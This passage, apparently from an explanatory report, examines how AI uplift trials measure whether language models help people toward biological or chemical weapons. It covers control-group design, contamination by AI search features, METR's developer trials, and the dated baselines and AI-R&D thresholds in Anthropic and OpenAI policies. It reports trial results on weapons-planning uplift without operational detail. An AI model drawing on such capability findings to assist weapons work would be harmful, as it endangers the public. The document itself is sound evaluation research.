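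The ratio also cannot exceed 1 ÷ c, where c is the control group's average score, because no score can exceed 100%. This limit affected a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had decided that risk would be acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and that a ratio of at least 5, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would indicate significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores with the model would have given a ratio of 4, below the threshold of 5. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75, which is also below its threshold. Participants using the model could still have exceeded the lower threshold of 2.8 by averaging more than 70%.

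Some studies report an odds ratio, which readers can easily mistake for a ratio of success rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That number is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. In the invented example, the ratio of 2.4 between success rates corresponds to an odds ratio of 4.5.

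Uplift can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at RAND, an American research organisation, in which teams planned a hypothetical attack. DailyAI, a news site, reported that teams with a language model produced slightly less viable plans than teams with only the internet.

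### Adding a group with an older model

In a trial with three groups, researchers randomly assign people to work without AI, with an older model or with the new one, and keep the task, time limit and scoring the same. Comparing the new-model group with the no-AI group gives the new model's full uplift. Comparing the new-model group with the older-model group gives the part of that uplift that the new model adds.

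Comparing the new model with the previous one takes far more people than comparing it with the control group. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 30 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 60%. A trial needs almost 390 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. A small trial that compares only successive models will therefore often miss a real increase.

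Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 compared a control group that had only the internet with a group using Opus 4 and a group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic reported that scores were 1.70 times the control group's with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4. Measured against Sonnet 4 instead of the control group, Opus 4's uplift would have been 21 points, or 1.5 times.

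Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 partly because the model was close to the 2.8 threshold, while it released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard. The caution about Opus 4 was reasonable. Anthropic reported margins of ±13 points for both the control and Opus 4 averages. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.6, so the true value could easily have been above 2.8.

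In April 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with both an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group without AI. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a virology protocol. Six had only the internet, ten also had Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than the internet-only group.

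The control group without AI helped to show how much the model contributed, but the threshold in this trial did not depend on that group's results. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

The same system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of a model, also shows why the groups should take part in the same trial. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using Opus 4.6 in a later one. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the earlier participants were also different people and could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

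### What the biology trials found

Few developers have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before. The main trials used different tasks, so their results should not be compared on a single scale.

| Trial | Participants | Control group's tools | Time allowed | Main result |
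|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Internet | Up to seven weeks, at most 80 hours per person | No significant difference in the viability of plans (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet | Five hours | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Basic internet resources | Up to two days | 63% ± 13 with the model, 25% ± 13 without |
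| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet with AI tools blocked | Eight weeks | 5.2% completed the main tasks with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet with AI search features off | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 28 biologists in three groups | Internet | 16 hours | 4.3 critical failures with the new model, 6.6 with the older one |
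| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 novices | Traditional search engine | One or two planning days | No material uplift under the rule set in advance |

All seven trials were designed to keep AI away from the control group, but the evidence that they succeeded varies. Hong and colleagues set the strictest limits, blocking AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on both the participants' devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

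OpenAI supervised its sessions and recorded the websites people visited. Its trial and RAND's both took place before Google began adding AI summaries to ordinary search results in May 2024, so their control groups probably used almost no AI. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use a search tab without AI answers and logged the use of models on the study's platform, but could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere.

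The other descriptions are less detailed. Gupta and colleagues refer to a "traditional search engine" and Anthropic to "basic internet resources". These phrases indicate an intention to exclude AI, which is weaker evidence than a block or a log. Anthropic also says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which is not quite the same as measuring it against no AI.

OpenAI and RAND reached similar conclusions in early 2024. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift". It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its chosen threshold for concern. More people reached that threshold with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

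Later written tests found larger effects. Zhang and colleagues, mainly from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices biology questions and computer-based problems. Novices with language models did better than the control group on seven of eight sets of tasks. On a test of practical virology, those with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for the control group and 22% for experts working without AI. The control group scored slightly higher on the remaining set, a design problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper, perhaps because much of the models' help would have been in finding that paper.

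These results depend on fewer people than a reader of the table might assume. The ten participants without a scientific background answered the six written or multiple-choice sets, out of eight in total, alternating between working with and without AI. The researchers assigned the other 47 participants at random, but each typically completed only one task. On the other hand, the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so someone more skilled at using the models might have gained more than the trial measured.

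In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants given models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, gained much less. The trial's five tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four of 77 people managed with models and five of 76 without. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

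Several explanations are plausible. Handling cells and equipment takes practice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models also often made mistakes in genetic design, and novices may have been unable to spot them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of use does not easily explain the result. Whatever the cause, a developer that relied only on Zhang and colleagues' written tests would probably overestimate how much these models helped novices in a laboratory.

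Gupta and colleagues' biology results show that a model can give expert advice without providing material uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of cases, above the researchers' warning level of 10%. Yet the plans were not enough better than the control group's to meet the researchers' rule for material uplift. A test of the model's answers alone would therefore have led to a warning that the comparison with a control group did not support.

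### What a null result shows

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with zero uplift, but may also be compatible with a large one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the ratio of completion rates with and without language models was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That result is consistent with language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

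The interval is wide because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the language-model group to complete the central tasks. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. With the completion rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

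Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative, although they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. It suggests that a very large effect on tasks like these is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

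An upper limit of this kind is more useful for a release decision than the label "not significant". To show that uplift is acceptably low, a developer could set a threshold for the largest uplift it would tolerate and check that the whole interval lies below it. With a threshold of 2.8, the figure Anthropic used for a different task, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate would pass this test, but with a threshold of 2 the trial would be inconclusive.

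The early studies were weaker still. OpenAI split its experts and its students into halves of only about 25 people each, and said that it could detect only very large effects. Mouton and colleagues at RAND had 15 teams and acknowledged that their results were sensitive to who was on each one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both organisations may have overstated their conclusions. RAND, for example, tested only whether people could write a plan, but announced that language models did not increase the risk of an attack.

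A strict decision rule can also produce a null result. Gupta and colleagues required improvement both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, and they set a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were testing many measures. These precautions reduce false alarms, but if a model helped people write new plans and not revise existing ones, the result would still be "no material uplift." In biology, that result therefore means that the model did not meet this rule, which is a weaker finding than no effect.

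Even a precise null result applies only to the models in the trial. RAND tested those available in the summer of 2023. Hong and colleagues ran most of their trial before GPT-5 came out, and participants had that model for only the last two weeks. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, since models, tools and users' skills will all improve. A positive result is more likely to hold for later models, because if one model helps novices substantially, a more capable successor without safeguards probably will too.

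In June 2026, ten months after the laboratory trial ended, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new kinds of weapon, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It reached the same conclusions about the later Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. These judgements include the effect on skilled and well-funded groups, so they do not contradict Hong and colleagues' findings about novices. A trial of novices using mid-2025 models also cannot show that newer models are safe to release.

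## What a control group without AI loses in realism

A developer might want a trial to measure either all the risk that AI has created or only how much one release changes what an attacker can do today. A control group without AI is suitable for measuring the total risk, because its members work much as an attacker would have before language models existed. It can't isolate the effect of one release, because an attacker who can't get the new model can still use older ones.

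In the earlier invented example, the new model raises success from 25% without AI to 60%, an uplift of 35 points. Withholding it would lower an attacker's chance of success by only 10 points, because last year's model already gives 50%. If last year's model had already raised success to 60%, withholding the new one would make no difference, yet a trial against a group without AI would still show an uplift of 35 points.

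The result also depends on what the treatment group can use. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave people models from several companies, which a real attacker could also have used, so their trials measured roughly what AI as a whole added at the time, but not how much any single model contributed. Anthropic's trials gave each treatment group one Claude model, so each result applies to a specific product but leaves out any extra help an attacker could get by combining it with other models.

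Researchers disagree about which tools and help the control group should have. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies allowed only a basic internet search, while others gave the control group human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so even "without AI" needs a definition. Paskov and colleagues warn that an outdated reference point makes a comparison unrealistic, but that changing it risks baseline drift. They advise researchers to choose a comparison that fits the decision the study is meant to inform, and to state which comparison they used. The sample was small, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

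### When AI reaches the control group

Measuring the total effect of AI requires a control group that works without it, which is now difficult to arrange. Search engines now place AI-written answers above their ordinary results, so participants can get help from AI while following the rules. Some of the web pages they open will also contain text that a language model wrote.

Participants in the control group may also use chatbots secretly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported in September that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people in the world, not counting people who use only other companies' models. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Someone in an uplift trial can open a chatbot on a phone during a break.

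If a share k of the control group gains the full benefit of AI, the group's success rate rises by k × u, where u is the true uplift. The measured uplift is then (1 − k) × u. In the invented example, u is 35 points, so if k is 0.3, the control group's success rate rises from 25% to 35.5% and the measured uplift falls to 24.5 points.

| Share of the control group using AI | Control group's success rate | Measured difference | Measured ratio |
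|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 35 points | 2.4 |
| 10% | 28.5% | 31.5 points | 2.1 |
| 30% | 35.5% | 24.5 points | 1.7 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 17.5 points | 1.4 |

The error makes a model look safer than it is, and how much this matters depends on the developer's rule for adding safeguards. The trial would miss a threshold of 20 points of uplift only if about 43% of the control group used AI, but a little over 14% would be enough for it to miss a threshold set at a ratio of 2. Contamination also makes a real effect harder to detect. With k at 0.3, the trial would need about 64 people in each group, instead of 30, for the same 80% chance of finding the difference.

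Dividing the measured uplift by 1 − k gives the true uplift only if control participants who used AI gained as much as the treatment group. Occasional users probably gain less. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, and they said they used it in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had gained the full benefit, the measured uplift would still have been about 95% of the true uplift. The reported AI use therefore cannot explain why the trial found so little uplift.

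AI answers in search results may help everyone in the control group. If they raise its success rate by 5 points, the measured uplift in the invented example falls from 35 points to 30. If better answers the following year raise it by 10 points instead of 5, a second trial of the same model would measure an uplift of only 25 points. The baseline would have moved, even though the researchers would still call this a control group without AI.

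Pay also affects how the control group behaves. In Zhang and colleagues' written tasks, most participants worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that poorly motivated people can set an artificially low human baseline, which makes a model seem riskier than it is. A bonus for success would make participants more like a determined attacker, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat by using a chatbot.

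### Skill and effort without AI

People who have grown used to AI may work worse without it than similar people did before it existed. They may be out of practice at searching for papers or finding their own mistakes, and younger participants may never have had much practice. In the invented example, suppose success without AI falls from 25% to 20%, while success with the new model stays at 60%. Measured uplift then rises from 35 percentage points to 40, and the ratio from 2.4 to 3.

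The extra 5 points reflect people's dependence on AI, not added danger. Attackers with the model succeed just as often as before, and only people working without it have become less capable. A developer that wants to know how much AI has raised risk since before chatbots should compare against the old success rate of 25%. A new trial can't measure that rate, because every participant has lived with chatbots for several years.

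The evidence for this loss of skill is thin. A software developer told METR (2026) that doing too much work without AI felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That remark describes discomfort, which doesn't show that the developer had become less able to do the work. Measuring the loss properly would require results from similar people who did the same task before chatbots were available.

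People's success with AI can also change while the model stays the same. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners might gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of learning to use it. Two trials of the same model a few years apart could find different uplift because people had become better at using AI, worse at working without it, or both.

Participants' expectations may also affect the results. People know whether they have a chatbot, and researchers have no placebo to give the control group, who might feel that they cannot succeed and stop trying. That would inflate the measured uplift. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the control group became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that language models would have helped, while people who had the models became less convinced that they did. But the two groups reported similar effort and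 frustration throughout, and similar numbers missed the attendance target (12 in the control group and 13 in the other), so discouragement probably did not distort this result much.

### METR's trials of software developers

Some people will not agree to work without AI. METR met this problem in its research on how much AI speeds up skilled programming work. Its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), ran from February to June 2025. According to Fortune, 16 developers took part and expected AI to make them faster. They chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to a participant on domenic.me. Work took 19% longer with AI.

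METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, submitted more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten from the original group | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
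| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In February 2026 METR announced that its new data gave an unreliable signal and that it was changing the study's design. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even though METR would pay them $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. In surveys, 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

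In an invented case, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It also thinks AI probably speeds them up more than it did in early 2025, but describes the data as very weak evidence for the size of that change.

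Some problems appeared after assignment. Developers were less likely to finish some of the tasks on which METR forbade AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed, so comparing times alone could mislead.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. That is plausible given what the developers said, but METR did not vary the pay within the trial, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

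Biology trials avoid part of this problem because researchers set the tasks, so participants can't withhold the ones where AI would help most. People can still refuse to join, and Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment. If the people who refuse are the heaviest and most skilful users of AI, a trial without them will understate what a skilful attacker could do with a model.

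METR is considering changes such as shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. Developers could then no longer hold back tasks based on how each might be assigned, but more of them might refuse to join because they could have to work without AI throughout. Biology trials usually assign people this way already. Hong and colleagues' volunteers, mostly undergraduates, still attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, but that was in the summer of 2025, and a similar group might be harder to recruit now.

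Comparing people who use the current model with people who use its successor would avoid most refusals, because everyone keeps some AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes such comparisons for economically valuable work. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using phased product launches, in which some customers get a new system before others, so the company does not have to recruit anyone. Both designs estimate the effect of one release but cannot measure the total effect of AI, since the people waiting for the new model still have the old one.

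### Supervision, filters and logs

Supervised sites give researchers the most control. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people worked on laptops supplied by the study, and the two groups used separate spaces, which made it harder for people with AI to pass its advice to the other group. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), put the trial's cost at $1.9 million, within the range of about $0.4 million to $2.9 million they gave for leading biology benchmarks. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial adds little.

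Time and staff are harder to find. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post therefore recommends running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each model in between. If the next trial found a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a closed model but not on an open-weight one.

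Supervision also ends when participants go home. Hong and colleagues banned participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions and the control group from using language models for help, but had to trust people to obey and report any lapses. A one-day trial would leave fewer opportunities to cheat, but it would be less realistic because an attacker could spend months on the work. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which longer, more natural trials let more AI into the control group, while short, tightly controlled ones may not reflect real use.

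Filters can remove chatbots and AI search answers from study devices, as Hong and colleagues' firewalls did, but only if the researchers know which tools to block. Search engines and office software keep adding AI features, so the block list needs updating throughout the trial. Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post questions. These limits kept out human help that a real attacker could have sought. An archived copy of the web could also exclude AI-written pages, although rebuilding an old set of tools brings other difficulties.

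Logs can show forbidden chatbot use on the study's equipment but not elsewhere, such as on a participant's own phone, a gap that Zhang and colleagues acknowledged. Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This takes little effort and gives an estimate of k, though people may still conceal what they did.

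The interviewees also suggested excluding people who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new error. Suppose 30 out of 100 people in the control group use AI, and they are mostly the weaker ones, who would have succeeded 11% of the time without it. The other 70 succeed 31% of the time. Without cheating, the group's average would have been 25%. Excluding the 30 leaves an average of 31%, so measured uplift falls from the true 35 points to 29. Excluding stronger participants would raise measured uplift instead. It is safer to report the result for everyone as assigned, and then a separate estimate that adjusts for those who broke the rules.

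Participants can also spread AI's advice by talking to each other. For people who work in teams or classes, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to how help could spread, for example by giving AI to a whole team or to none of it. But members of a team tend to succeed or fail together, so 60 people in 12 teams usually provide less information than 60 people working separately, and the trial has to be larger.

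### Reusing earlier control results

A developer could keep one good set of control results and compare later groups with it. The developer would not have to find new volunteers willing to work without AI for every new model, and later changes to search engines could not affect the control results. METR says the laboratory trial helped establish how well novices do, which experts had disagreed about, and that this will make larger uplift in future trials easier to interpret.

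*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes something similar for office and programming work. Researchers would time people using the latest AI on tasks where they know or can estimate how long an engineer took without AI in 2022. The post estimates a cost of about $10,000 for each new model, assuming 50 tasks averaging an hour each. Work in specialised fields such as cybersecurity could cost ten times as much.

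A stored result is only as precise as the original trial. In Hong and colleagues' control group, 6.6% of people completed the central tasks, but by a standard calculation the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%. If 22% of a later group succeeded with a newer model, the apparent gain would be about 15 points. But the later group's success rate could be between roughly 1.5 and 8 times the true control rate, even before allowing for uncertainty in the later group's result.

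Random assignment also no longer makes the groups comparable, because they come from different years. The later participants may have better schooling or more experience with laboratory equipment, and any such difference would look like uplift. Even small changes in the instructions or supplies could have the same effect. A later team can check for such differences only if the first team kept detailed records, and many teams do not. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies of human performance used to judge AI models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for robust comparisons.

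Tasks also become outdated. A model may have seen a published task and its solution during training, so a high score could reflect memory. Some tasks become so easy for AI that people using it nearly always succeed, and those tasks can no longer show whether a better model provides more uplift. According to the LessWrong post, existing timings should be useful for models from 2026 and 2027 but probably not for later ones. Replacing the tasks would require finding people to attempt new ones without AI, which is the difficulty that stored results were supposed to avoid.

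One compromise is to run a small new control group alongside each later trial and compare its score with the original control group's. A close match would support reusing the old result, although a group of ten or twenty people could detect only a large change. A lower score might mean people had lost skill or the new recruits were less able, while a higher one might mean some had used AI. Researchers would need logs and information about the participants to tell these explanations apart.

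## Dated snapshots of tools, models and progress

A developer that cannot recruit people to work without AI can use a dated snapshot instead. The snapshot may include some AI. If a developer chooses the models of 2023, for example, it measures only what has changed since then.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts two approaches. Under a static historical standard, a company sets its threshold at one point in time and never adjusts it, whatever other companies do. Under a marginal assessment, the company asks what its model adds to what is already possible. The Forum considers static standards clearer and more consistent. It worries that marginal assessments could lead to "risk creep", or baseline drift. A single irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

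Another problem with static standards, the Forum points out, is that real threats change over time, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI. In an invented example, a novice had a 25% chance of completing a dangerous project with the tools of 2021. By 2026, cheaper laboratory services and newly published methods would have raised that to 32% without any AI, and the newest model raises it to 60%. A comparison with 2021 gives an uplift of 35 percentage points, but AI accounts for only 28 of them. The developer can exclude the other 7 by using a baseline that keeps the AI tools of 2021 but updates everything else to 2026.

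Companies' wordings differ in what they hold fixed. OpenAI refers to the "tools available in 2021", which seems to hold fixed everything a novice might use. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 mentions a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which holds just the models fixed.

### The dates that companies chose

In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help beyond "unlimited access" to tools available in 2021. Assuming unlimited access makes the baseline stronger and the measured uplift smaller, because it gives novices journals and databases they might not be able to afford in reality. The 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, but includes some AI. By the end of 2021, developers could use GPT-3, an early language model, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold, which predicts the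 shapes of proteins.

OpenAI probably did not mean to count such systems. To decide which dangers to track, it considers whether someone could cause the harm with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI", and it gives 2021 as an example date for those tools. Its High threshold, however, does not include the phrase about frontier AI.

For research automation, OpenAI uses a later date, 2024. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". The cybersecurity thresholds have no date. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and a bottleneck that an earlier model has already removed may no longer count as existing. OpenAI still applies these thresholds. After rating GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High,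 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) repeats the 2021 baseline for novices. But the tier just below it describes models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and gives no date. Search engines now include AI answers, so a model could fit both tiers by adding little to a 2026 search engine but a great deal to the tools of 2021.

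Anthropic has changed its wording more often. In its May 2025 policy, it compared what attackers could do with full access to a model against what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start. In a footnote, it admitted that the comparison was "hard to make in practice" and explained that the aim was to measure risk relative to the world in 2023.

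Its trials only loosely matched that definition. The Claude Opus 4 trial lasted at most two days rather than a year, and its control group worked without AI, although the 2023 internet included ChatGPT and, from March, GPT-4.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it left the 2023 baseline out of both of its chemical and biological thresholds. In May it brought the date back, in a footnote to only one of them. That threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom the team would "otherwise" have to recruit. The footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic kept this wording in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. The threshold for helping people with basic training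 make known weapons, which the novice trials address, still has no date.

| Policy | Danger | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices making known biological or chemical weapons | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Faster AI research | OpenAI researchers' 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cyberattacks | "Existing bottlenecks", undated |
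| Anthropic, May 2025 | Novices making weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Known and novel weapons | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023, as an example |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known weapons | None stated |

Including a reference date in a policy also does not guarantee that anyone makes the comparison. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models, and mentioned the best models of 2023. But it ran no uplift trial for Opus 4.8, arguing that the model was less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged below the threshold for novel weapons.

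That reasoning can work if the company has compared the earlier model with the snapshot. But Anthropic judged Mythos Preview under version 3.1 of the policy, in which the threshold had no 2023 baseline. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, adds that Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview in two of the biology evaluations, so Opus 4.8 was not weaker in every relevant respect.

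When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated the model as High under its dated threshold as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because OpenAI adds safeguards before it knows whether a model has crossed the threshold, the exact contents of the 2021 snapshot matter less than they would if a company wanted to show that its model was still below the threshold.

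### Rates of progress as snapshots

Some companies also worry that AI will speed up AI research so much that new dangers appear faster than people can respond. These companies compare the current pace of progress with an earlier one, because a list of old tools is little use for measuring such a speedup.

In May 2025, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024. Effective compute treats a better training method as if it were extra computing power. The estimate multiplies three yearly factors: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. A model would reach the threshold if it led to two years of progress at this rate in one year. Yearly gains multiply, so two years give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

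The pace of progress is hard to measure even over a fixed period, and the least certain factor here has a large effect on the threshold. That factor is the 3, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. Without it, growth would be about 11.8 times a year and the threshold about 140, a ninth as high.

The February 2026 policy kept the 2018–2024 period but dropped the figure of 35. In April, Anthropic dropped the period as well. The new test was whether AI capabilities were improving, or would soon improve, at double the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. Automation also had to be a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a clarification. Readers could have taken the old wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, while the company meant a doubling of overall progress. The two can differ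 considerably, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to run.

However, the reference point also changed, from the average pace of 2018–2024 to the pace the industry would have today without AI's help. The 2018–2024 average is a fact about the past, even if estimates of it improve. The company can only guess at the new reference point, and must do so again each time it applies the test.

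Anthropic illustrates the new test with an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined 9-fold yearly increase. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which gives a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. These are example figures, so they do not show that Anthropic lowered its threshold from about 1,000 to 81.

In July, Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that the company has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. Measuring over several generations prevents one unusually good release from setting the reference rate. Suppose the historical rate was 9-fold a year. Computing power then becomes scarce, and progress without AI would slow to 3-fold a year, but AI research tools bring it back up to 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate, because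 two years of 3-fold progress (3 × 3) now take one year. The threshold could therefore count as crossed under the April test, but not under the July test, which requires 81-fold progress a year (9 × 9).

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is less likely when the overall pace is steady. This is sensible for that purpose, but the July test can miss a period in which research already depends heavily on AI and the pace has not yet risen. The historical comparison does have the advantage of staying fixed, because once AI contributes significantly to all research, no later period can qualify as a reference. Outsiders could check this only if Anthropic named the period and published its rate, and the policy includes neither.

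OpenAI uses the pace of progress in 2024 as a reference point. One sign that its Critical threshold has been reached is that, for several months, improvements as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a threshold of three times a company's own earlier pace, counting only progress in software. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance used to halve every 12 months, the company would reach the threshold when it halved every four months. Twice the earlier pace would serve as a warning.

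| Proposal or policy | Reference pace | Pace that meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Average of early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Expected pace without significant AI contributions | 2 times |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The same, and the fastest extended pace observed without them | 2 times both |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | 5 times, for several months |
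| Forethought | The company's own earlier software progress | 3 times |

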